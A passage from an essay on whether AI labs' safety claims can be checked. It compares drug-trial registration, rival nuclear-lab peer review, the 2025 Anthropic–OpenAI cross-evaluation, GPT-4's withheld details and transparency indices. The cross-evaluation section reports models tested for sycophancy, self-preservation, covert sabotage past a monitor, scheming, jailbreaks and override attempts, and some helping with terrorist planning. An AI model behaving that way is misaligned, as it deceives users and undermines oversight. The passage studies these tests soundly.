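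Careless methods do not seem to be the reason. Lundh and his co-authors found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, concealed the assignment or followed patients up. Sponsored studies more often did well on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The two kinds of study also did not differ in the risk of selective outcome reporting. This finding is less reassuring, because an assessor who has only the article may not notice that its authors switched the outcome. In sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed with the results less often than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83).

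A sponsor can also get a favourable result by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, which covers 157 trials in three leading journals, found that industry-funded trials more often compared the new drug with a placebo or with nothing. A drug can pass such a test and still be worse than the treatment patients already have. Another, more innocent possibility is that companies pay for large trials mainly when they have good reason to expect success. The pooled ratios cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, readers cannot use a checklist of good methods to tell which sponsored results to discount.

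### The repairs

The simplest remedy is to require companies to register trials before they begin. If a company has to announce a trial and its primary outcome before it enrols patients, it cannot later deny that the trial took place, and readers can notice if the outcome changes. The United States opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few sponsors used it at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that they would make advance registration a condition of publication. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the registration rate rose by 73 per cent in five months the following year. The editors had no legal power, but companies wanted the prestige of a journal article. Many journals that officially support the rule still publish trials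 that were registered late or never.

Outsiders can learn from registration that a trial exists, but not how it ended. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 therefore made registration compulsory for many trials and added a public database for basic results. A result could now reach the public even if the company did not write an article or no editor wanted one. Compliance has been poor. Turner and colleagues reported in 2022 that more than $5 billion in fines had built up under the act and that the government had collected none of them, which they blamed on a lack of political will. The sum does not show what proportion of sponsors broke the rule, but it does show that those who did were usually not made to pay a fine.

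Posted summaries would not have exposed the worst problem with Study 329, which was that staff had left side effects out of the summary tables. Only the individual patients' records could show that. The study's internal report, which was on GSK's website, was enough to show that paroxetine had not worked. Access to patient-level data is therefore a separate remedy, and it is expensive even when the company cooperates.

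The 2022 study gives the best indication of whether the rules worked. Turner's new team repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The FDA had judged 15 of these trials positive, and all 15 had appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven (47 per cent) had appeared as negative. Among the older drugs, four of 37 negative trials (11 per cent) had done so, a slightly different count from the 2008 paper's. The inflation of effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. The researchers found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs.

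Eight negative trials remained hidden or disguised. Two had appeared only in a joint article, which departed from the planned method of handling dropouts and emphasised a significant combined result. The other six were unpublished, and the study's list has no public registry number for any of them. Every negative trial with a registry number was published in some form. Registration may explain this, but the registered trials may simply have been more recent, from a time when companies already expected scrutiny. Turner and colleagues thought the new rules had played a major role, but accepted that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway.

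### Confidential readers with and without legal power

The FDA's own analysis is the remedy most relevant to a company with secrets to protect. A manufacturer can keep its raw data from competitors but must show the data to independent statisticians at the agency. The FDA can require this because the company needs its approval. The agency also receives the protocol before the results exist, so it knows what should be reported and can see when something is missing.

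The researchers who reopened Study 329 also read confidential records, but GSK approved their plan of analysis, chose the software and did not let them print the records. When they found pages missing, they could report this publicly but could not compel anyone to produce the pages. Their one advantage over the FDA's staff was that they could publish whatever they concluded.

A reviewer given access by the company can usually vouch only for what it has seen. It may find an error, which is valuable, but it cannot easily establish that the company has shown it every relevant test. Most outside reviewers of frontier labs are in this position, including METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and gets access by agreement with the companies. A reviewer with legal power to demand records is better placed to say that the record is complete. But unless it also publishes what it knows, people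 who rely on other sources may never learn it, as happened with antidepressants.

### Where AI safety tests differ

These repairs would be hard to copy directly for AI. No US agency has to approve a frontier model before its release, so none can obtain a full set of results the way the FDA can. A lab that withheld an unfavourable test result would not lose permission to sell the model.

AI also lacks agreed endpoints. Psychiatrists had a standard depression scale, and SmithKline Beecham committed to a four-point difference before it treated anyone. There is no comparable scale for how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Companies mostly choose their own tests and pass marks, so an outsider may have no protocol that would show whether a company had changed them.

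AI models also change faster than drugs. Paroxetine was the same compound in 2015 as in 1994, so a reanalysis two decades later could still inform a prescription. AI companies change their models every few months, and a review that took as long as the one of Study 329 would often describe a product its maker had already withdrawn. Tests of AI models are also much easier to repeat and discard than drug trials. A drug trial involves hundreds of patients and several hospitals, so many people outside the company know about it, whereas a lab can test a model many times in private and report the run it prefers.

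Safety tests of AI models resemble the search for side effects in Study 329 more than the measurement of benefit. A drug company has a reason to look hard for a benefit, but a company looking for danger in its own product would usually prefer to find none, and a weak search will generally find none. Le Noury's team could refute the claim of benefit from a protocol and a summary report, but it needed the patients' individual records to show how the company had undercounted the harms. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to those records is the full transcripts of its tests, which a table of summary scores cannot replace.

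## Nuclear weapons laboratories: secret peer review between rivals

American nuclear weapons scientists cannot publish their designs for outsiders to criticise, so they rely on a rival laboratory to review them. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California both design nuclear weapons, and their scientists have the security clearances to examine each other's work. This is the best precedent for arguing that organized skepticism can work without publication.

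### Why the government founded a rival to Los Alamos

Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs and was the only US nuclear weapons design laboratory until the government founded a second at Livermore in 1952. According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), Edward Teller and other physicists thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. The government also expected scientists to do better work if equally skilled peers challenged them, and it wanted to reduce the risk of blind spots. Livermore's charter told it to pursue designs deliberately different from Los Alamos's. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but it was having successes by 1955.

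Los Alamos and Livermore held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, and the decisive check on a design was to explode the device. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and some results differed greatly from the best predictions. Scientists at each laboratory reviewed the other's work only occasionally, often after a failed test. In one famous case, Los Alamos showed that an X-ray laser being developed at Livermore could not work.

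### Review after the end of testing

Since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, the design laboratories have had to judge ageing weapons from simulations, old test data and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They express their confidence in a weapon as a ratio, M/U, where M is the margin by which the weapon should exceed its minimum required performance and U is the uncertainty about that margin. The ratio depends heavily on expert judgement, so a mistaken assumption could make a weapon look more reliable than it is.

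Los Alamos and Livermore therefore began to review each other's work more often and more formally. They use different computer codes and physics models. When two teams with different assumptions get similar results, both laboratories have more confidence in them, and when the results differ, the teams try to find out why. The National Academies committee learned that the laboratories had settled some long-standing differences about plutonium by examining how well each laboratory's approach fitted the data.

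Every year, the directors of both laboratories must report by letter on the condition of the weapons they are responsible for. In 2008 they and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that oversees the laboratories, set up a process that gives each director an independent assessment from a team at the other laboratory. The team uses its own codes and reports directly to the director who asked for the assessment. That director also hears the weapon's own design team respond before writing the annual letter. Since 2003 the law has also required a red team, a group that looks for serious flaws. Its members come from both design laboratories and from Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts.

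### What the National Academies found

Congress ordered the 2015 National Academies study, and NNSA sponsored it. The committee members all held security clearances and had worked in universities, national laboratories and industry. They visited the three laboratories and sent questions in advance, but they relied on each laboratory to choose the speakers. Senior managers from all three laboratories attended every meeting, so a junior scientist with a complaint about the reviews would probably not have raised it there.

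The committee concluded that peer review at the laboratories was mostly "healthy and robust". Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them entirely internal. In one case, a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error that Sandia's reviewers had missed in a safety system. In another, someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had no weapons experience suggested a better way to study ageing plutonium, and both design laboratories adopted it.

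These examples support including reviewers from outside the weapons community. The committee warned that a review group of only insiders may be too close to the work to see subtle weaknesses. It wanted Sandia to use more outside experts. It also found that Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance for most of their reviews.

The National Academies committee also looked for problems that peer review had missed and found no clear cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because without nuclear tests, a flaw that every reviewer missed could remain hidden. Reviews had also seldom led to major changes in direction. The committee attributed this to the designers being very good and often catching their own mistakes while preparing for a review. That is plausible, but reviewers who shared the designers' assumptions would also have found little to change.

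The committee was much more worried about design competition. The laboratories had not held a competition that took a design as far as a prototype since 1992. The share of staff who had designed or tested a weapon was falling and would reach zero in about a decade. Losing these people could weaken peer review too, because they had seen confident predictions fail. The committee recommended regular competitions to build prototypes that would never enter the stockpile. It also urged the two design laboratories to keep their methods separate. Some observers feared that staff transfers and shared codes were making the laboratories too alike to check each other independently.

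Rivalry also caused problems. In the design study for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, each laboratory's team criticised the other's design at a large meeting, in front of NNSA and Defense Department officials. The criticism improved both designs, but it caused resentment between the laboratories and a mistrust of NNSA that persisted in 2015. The annual assessments go more smoothly, partly because only the director receives the results and no funding depends on them. Competition gives reviewers a reason to look for faults, but scientists are more likely to resist criticism when they could lose a project by accepting it.

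### JASON and the age of plutonium

Plutonium decays radioactively, so the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, or pits, may become less reliable as they age. Los Alamos and Livermore began a joint study of the problem in 1997. According to the Arms Control Association, the laboratories had concluded by 2006 that pits would last at least 85 years, up from an earlier estimate of 45 to 60. The finding mattered for public spending because the sooner pits wear out, the sooner a country has to manufacture new ones.

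Congress required a review by JASON, an independent panel of academic scientists who advise the government and can see classified evidence. The National Academies committee called JASON's members outside experts rather than peers, since they may come from other disciplines and be unable to do the work themselves. JASON examined the laboratories' assessment when it was nearly complete. According to NNSA's press release *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability Soon* (2006), JASON concluded that most types of pit had credible lifetimes of at least 100 years. For the other types, the laboratories had proposed remedies or were already applying them.

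In Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*, Los Alamos director Terry Wallace said that his laboratory disagreed significantly with JASON, because ageing also affects how plutonium interacts with other parts of the weapon. But Los Alamos had a stake in the question. A plan that NNSA adopted in 2018 called for the laboratory to make 30 new pits a year, and a shorter pit life would strengthen the case for making them.

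Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium expert and former director of Los Alamos, alleged that scientists at the two laboratories had been under pressure to agree on a position that JASON could review, and that they had left important questions unresolved. If he is right, JASON saw less disagreement than there was, and the main benefit of having two laboratories was partly lost. Hecker also blamed JASON's conclusions for a sharp decline in research on ageing. JASON later found, in a 2019 letter, that this research had not received enough priority. NNSA (2020) sent the letter to Congress with responses from both laboratories.

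The evidence since then has mostly been reassuring. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) concluded that the plutonium was ageing slowly and that the changes seen so far did not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. These findings are consistent with the 2006 estimate but do not confirm it, because the unclassified summary gives no lifetime in years and the laboratories do not expect to finish their updated assessments until fiscal year 2030. JASON also warned that some statistical analyses of old data were risky and needed rigorous external review.

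Outsiders can check very little of this. The findings of the 2019 letter are in a classified appendix. A copy of the unclassified 2026 summary released that July had JASON's entire text blanked out. The blank pages are marked with the code for the freedom-of-information exemption that covers internal government deliberations, not the one for classified secrets. Another copy with the text intact is public, but it contains conclusions and no data.

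### Why the reviews worked, and for whom

Both design laboratories work for the government, which owns their secrets and needs the weapons to function. It can therefore order one laboratory to open its files to the other without either losing customers. Reviewers see a weapon's design, test history and inspection results, so they can build their own model of it, which they could hardly do from a summary by the designers.

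The reviewers' careers are also fairly secure. A Livermore scientist who finds fault with a Los Alamos weapon still works for Livermore, and JASON's academics have their main jobs outside both laboratories. Hecker's account suggests that this protection has limits when managers want agreement. Finally, the laboratories have records of real explosions. A model of a weapon must reproduce that weapon's test results, so two teams cannot settle a dispute just by agreeing with each other.

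The most serious objection is that everyone involved belongs to a small community with the same customer and similar training. Different codes protect against an error in one of them, but not against an assumption that both laboratories share. Even the 2015 committee's members had clearances and existing connections to the laboratories. The government may also prefer a particular answer, for example when it has already decided to build a pit factory.

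Secret review can be good enough for the government, which can question the reviewers, read the classified evidence and pay for more experiments. Citizens who want to know whether the country needs new plutonium pits have to trust a summary. A frontier AI lab would put the public in the same position if it asked them to believe a safety claim based on a confidential review.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

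The nearest AI counterpart is an exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI. In early summer 2025, each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Like the weapons laboratories, they were competitors with enough expertise to find faults in each other's work.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In the largest test, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude played the users in thousands of simulated conversations, and Claude also scored the results. The researchers checked whether the models would help with harmful requests, agree excessively with users (sycophancy), try to preserve themselves, or engage in whistleblowing unprompted. They also tested whether the models could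 carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing.

They found that no model from either company was "egregiously misaligned". On most tests, o3 did about as well as Anthropic's best models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, including planning terrorist attacks, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, including Anthropic's.

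OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were very good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and slightly better than o3. They did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, though in one jailbreak test Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. In tests for invented facts, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming overall.

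Each company published results in which its rival's models beat its own, which is some evidence of good faith. Readers could also see the results, as they seldom can with weapons reviews. However, the companies chose their own tests and shared their results with each other before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings.

Access was much narrower than at the weapons laboratories. Each company used the other's public programming interface, with some safety filters relaxed, so it did not see unreleased models, training data or internal test records. Anthropic left out tests that required the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, which it could not read. Anthropic's software was also designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 per cent of conversations. Anthropic's researchers thought such problems explained most of Claude's higher success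 rate at hidden sabotage, so they put little weight on exact comparisons.

A more important difference was what the reviewers checked. A Livermore team examines the evidence for a judgement that the director of Los Alamos is about to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI tested how each other's models behaved, but neither reviewed the other's evidence that a model was safe to release. Two months later, Anthropic asked its own reviewers and METR, but not a rival, to review an argument of that kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

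Both companies called the exchange a pilot, and it is unclear whether they have repeated it. OpenAI suggested that shared testing tools would make future rounds easier. Anthropic expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take so much organising. It thought that publishing its tests might work better on a large scale. The companies took part by choice, whereas the weapons laboratories must have a red team challenge their assessments every year.

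## The GPT-4 technical report and the reports that followed it

Outsiders can read a great deal about most leading AI models, but the companies that sell the models write nearly all of it. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a technical report, which describes the model and has not gone through a journal's peer review. It may add a system card, which covers the abilities, risks and safeguards the company tested before release. In March 2023 OpenAI published a 98-page technical report on its model GPT-4 but disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model.

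### What OpenAI withheld, and its two reasons

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained to predict the next piece of text. The training data came from public sources, such as the internet, and from other companies under licence. OpenAI then adjusted the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. The report gives no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset or the training method.

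OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding details of GPT-4 were "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason, because OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its work quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, once models could easily do great harm.

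Competition and safety justify keeping information from different people. Competition is a reason to keep a method from other AI companies, but not from a university statistician who will never build a rival model. Safety is a reason to keep dangerous material from people who might misuse it. OpenAI acknowledged that openness had scientific value and planned to show further details to additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh that value against competition and safety. It did not promise that these advisers could make their views public.

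### From staged release to secrecy

OpenAI had first withheld a language model four years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible English, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Over the following months it released successively larger versions while looking for signs of misuse, a practice that became known as staged release. It published the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

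OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 in 2020 but kept the model on its own computers. *Generative Pre-trained Transformer* (2023), a review of GPT models, gives the size as about 175 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and notes that people could use GPT-3 only through an online programming interface, or API. OpenAI kept the size of GPT-4 secret too. Its secrecy around GPT-2 had been temporary, and it had said what it was watching for in the meantime, but it set no such condition for disclosing how it had made GPT-4.

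The argument behind the fears about GPT-2 is serious, even though the fears themselves look exaggerated now. A company cannot recall a model's weights, the full set of its parameters, once people have downloaded them, and anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. Publishing a better training method may help a careless developer as much as a careful one. Even a safety test can be dangerous to publish if it contains good questions about making a pathogen. Merton's communalism makes no exception for findings like these, and few people would want weapons laboratories to follow it.

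Still, the safety argument is much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. Weights, working jailbreaks and dangerous biology questions would help someone who wanted to do harm, but it is hard to see how the number of times a company ran a test would. Secrecy also does not prevent all the harm. The Berkeley computer scientist Emma Pierson thinks AI research can speed up the development of models with serious social and safety problems whether or not companies publish it.

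### What readers lose with each omission

Without a model's size and architecture, outsiders cannot repeat a claim about how its abilities grew. OpenAI claimed that it could predict some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, and it considered such predictions important for safety because developers could prepare for a new ability before it appeared. It fitted this curve to the smaller models:

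L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the amount of computation used in training, or compute. L is the final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve predicted GPT-4's loss accurately. But OpenAI's chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1 and shows the other models' compute as fractions of it, so readers can see that the points lie near the curve but cannot work out how much compute any of the models used. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) tries to infer GPT-4's size from the chart by assuming that GPT-4 followed older published scaling laws. The result implies about 60 times as much training text as OpenAI had available for GPT-3, and nobody outside OpenAI could say whether that was right.

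OpenAI made a similar prediction for a set of programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and charted the results for only the third easiest group. It wrote that the predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except for the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI had "registered" these predictions before training finished, but it named no public register where readers could look them up, as they can for many drug trials.

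Readers who do not know what was in the training data cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. The training data also contained a minority of the questions in the professional and academic exams used to test GPT-4. OpenAI ran each exam again without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. This was good practice, but only OpenAI could do it. Safety tests have the same problem, because a model may behave well in a famous test of deception because its training data described the test. Outsiders also cannot check a company's claim that it removed dangerous material, such as papers on enhancing viruses, from the training data.

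The amount of compute used to train a new model is a rough guide to how much more capable it is than the last one. A company may argue that a model needs no new safeguards because it is only slightly more capable than one already on sale. If outsiders knew that the company had used ten times as much compute, they would have good reason to ask for more tests. Without that figure, they have to accept the company's own measure of the difference.

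Details of the training method matter because a company can train a model to pass a test. If developers rewarded a model for refusing certain requests, a later test with similar requests is weak evidence of how it will respond to unfamiliar ones. The result might still be useful to a customer who expects only familiar requests. But showing that the model is generally safe requires tests unlike its training, and outsiders can't identify those tests without knowing how it was trained.

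### How many times did the company run the test?

The number of test runs is easy to disclose, and leaving it out can make a result look much better than it is. If a company asks a model 100 times for help with a weapon and the model refuses every time, the failure rate may still be above zero. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in 100 trials is (1 − p)^100, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3 per cent. The 100 refusals therefore support a failure rate below about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

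Now suppose the true failure rate is 3 per cent, and the company runs five sets of 100 but reports only the best. The probability that any one set contains no failures is 0.97^100, or about 0.048. The probability that all five sets contain at least one failure is 0.952^5, or about 0.78. So the company has about a 22 per cent chance of getting a set with no failures to report, compared with about 5 per cent if it ran only one set.

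| Sets of 100 run | Chance of at least one clean set if the true rate is 3% | What a clean best set supports at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | A rate below 3.0% |
| 5 | 22% | A rate below 4.5% |
| 20 | 62% | A rate below 5.8% |

Someone who saw all five sets would expect about 15 failures in 500 trials, so the one clean set would not mislead them. The company could leave the others out without being dishonest. Its engineers may have found a bug in the first set and rewritten the instructions after the second, and they may sincerely believe that only the last set counts. Readers can judge those reasons only if they know how many sets there were and why the company discarded some. Full disclosure can also help the company, because five clean sets would support a failure rate below 0.6 per cent.

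Even this calculation overstates what most real tests can show. A hundred rewordings of one request are not independent trials, since a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Attackers also keep trying until a request works and then reuse it, rather than choosing requests at random.

### What companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic record of what AI companies disclose about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models like GPT-4. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce it. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with a point for each adequate disclosure. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, 30 the model and its tests, and 36 its use. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The team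 compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle, but they scored very low on the items missing from the GPT-4 report. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing what went into the model. Google and OpenAI earned nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed how much compute they had used. IBM's score suggests that a company can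 sell AI without secrecy, although IBM has much less of a lead to protect than OpenAI.

The 2025 average is hard to compare with the averages of 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024 because the researchers changed the indicators. Fifty-five were new, only nine stayed the same, and the team made some of the others stricter. The fall from 58 to 40 may therefore partly reflect the new indicators rather than greater secrecy. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which was still reporting on the third edition in October 2026, rightly urged caution about the comparison.

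Companies' participation and individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline than the average score. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain facts. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

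Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, describes the same pattern. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), the survey found that companies released notable models in 2025 most often through APIs and seldom with their training code. The survey also cites the drop from 58 to 40, but those scores come from the Transparency Index, so they do not independently confirm the decline.

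Companies that let people download their models do not necessarily disclose much more. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can test such a model as often as they like, a great advantage over a closed one, but they still can't check whether its training data included the test questions.

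The Transparency Index also gives a fair idea of what companies include in their system cards and what they omit. It covered OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, both flagship models in 2025. Both companies reported risk tests when they released the models, named outside parties that had evaluated risks, and published some evidence that their safeguards worked. Neither released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the risk tests, and of the 13 companies in the index, only IBM did. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its capability tests, although OpenAI had published figures on this overlap for each exam GPT-4 took.

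Security concerns explain only some of these gaps. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn the point for it. Wan and his co-authors thought companies could disclose this with little or no loss of security. They attributed other gaps to causes such as copyright lawsuits over training data and companies' fear of being held liable for risks they report.

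### The 317 companies

In a preprint posted in July 2026, Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis examined scientific papers, a more traditional kind of disclosure, from all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that had existed between 1998 and 2025. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies how research is done, had questioned the blood-testing company Theranos in 2015 because it had published no peer-reviewed studies. Theranos turned out to be a fraud, and he wondered whether AI companies had a similar gap in peer-reviewed research.

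The team counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints that had a company researcher as first or corresponding author, which suggested that the company had led the work. In *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, 许 (2026) reports a total of 2,077 publications, a third of them preprints.

According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of the AI unicorns, or 52.4 per cent, had no qualifying paper. Sixteen companies produced 60 per cent of the papers and received 92 per cent of the citations. OpenAI received 39.4 per cent of the citations and Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company, 26.6 per cent. Even OpenAI, with about 4,500 employees, had only eight researchers with five or more qualifying papers. The correlation between a company's valuation and its number of papers was almost zero (0.017), so investors do not seem to reward publication.

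The 52.4 per cent figure is weaker evidence about frontier labs than it seems. Many AI companies build products on existing methods and may have no scientific discovery to report. The sample also excludes Google, because it is not a private start-up. The figures for OpenAI are more relevant, and they show why citations are a poor measure of openness. A company can collect citations for years from papers it published when it was more open, even if outsiders cannot examine its newest models.

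Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, pointed out that the study had not counted blog posts and technical reports. He said peer review can take months or years, so many companies announce their work that way and sometimes release code or data with it. He thought where a company published mattered less than whether it released enough code, data or weights for others to verify the work and build on it. This is a good reply to the headline figure, but it does not defend the GPT-4 report, because OpenAI released software for running tests but not the weights, the data or the training code.

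Other researchers defended the companies on commercial grounds. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that drug companies can protect published findings with patents, while AI companies often gain little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta gave the example of the Transformer design, which Google published in 2017 and partly patented, but which nobody pays Google to use. "It's not the company's job to advance science, right?" he said, in an extract that Roughly Daily reproduced. He is right, but a company that wants the public to believe its safety claims still needs to offer evidence.

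### Do the test results support the conclusions?

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for publishing many results without explaining why those results show that their models are safe enough to release. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website about what AI companies do for safety. He examined the tests that the companies used to argue that their models lacked dangerous abilities.

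Stein-Perlman's first example was o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which meant they had not crossed its threshold for high risk. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was close to losing its usefulness, and o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested that o3 might well be dangerous, and OpenAI had not explained why it concluded otherwise or what score would have changed that conclusion.

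OpenAI may have had good reasons. For example, o3 might have failed to guide a novice through laboratory work even if it could answer questions about it. But OpenAI did not give its reasons, so readers could not evaluate them. SmithKline Beecham had at least decided in advance what would count as success for paroxetine.

Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. They may leave out tools that a real user would have, or allow only one attempt at a task. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it as about 0.72 with several attempts allowed. Readers need to know how many attempts a company allowed and how many sets of tests it ran, because it can look better by allowing too few attempts in a test of dangerous abilities, or by running many sets in a test of safeguards and reporting the best.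 He admitted that he had picked striking examples, because companies disclosed too little for a systematic analysis. In one, Meta had tested a model's hacking ability so poorly that other researchers raised a score from 5 to 100 per cent, though he accepted that the model was not dangerous.

One reader, replying under the essay, defended Anthropic's very high thresholds for danger. The reader argued that current tests do not require a model to remember much or to keep learning over a long project, so a high score exaggerates what the model could do in real life. That might justify releasing a model that beats experts on a test, but the reader agreed that Anthropic should have explained its reasoning. Stein-Perlman doubted that test results had much influence on companies' decisions. If he is right, better reports would mainly help outsiders, who have few other ways to judge those decisions.

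Wan and colleagues noted that several companies had since said they needed safeguards to reduce the biological risks of their models to an acceptable level. Such a company has to show that its safeguards rarely fail, but no longer has to show that its model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. The number of test runs matters a great deal in showing that failures are rare.

Researchers have proposed standard contents for these reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, and recommends more transparency where companies still disclose little. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluators also describe themselves. It found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level of access to the model.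 Readers therefore often cannot tell whether the outside experts who tested a model depended on the company for money or had more access than a customer would.

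## Company AI results put to outside checking: AlphaFold 3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's mathematics

AI companies sometimes submit a result to outside judgement instead of only describing it in their own reports. Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek published work on their models in the journal *Nature*, and in October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model. Outsiders could check different things in each case. At least one of *Nature*'s referees had to judge AlphaFold 3 without the code, whereas anyone could download DeepSeek's R1. Many of OpenAI's proofs came in a form that a computer can check without information about the model that wrote them.

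### AlphaFold 3: a paper without the code

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2, and other scientists adapted it to new problems such as protein design. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 8 May 2024) introduced a version that also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, a company founded to apply DeepMind's AI research to drug discovery. The article came with pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a computer cannot run. Other scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, for non-commercial purposes and at most ten times a day.

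Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, one of the referees, had asked repeatedly for the code and never got it. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*, they did not give him a chance to review the revised paper. He and nine other scientists then wrote an open letter to *Nature*. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months. The website also accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so nobody could test one of the paper's central claims, that AlphaFold 3 works on new drug-like molecules. More than 1,000 scientists had signed by the end of May.

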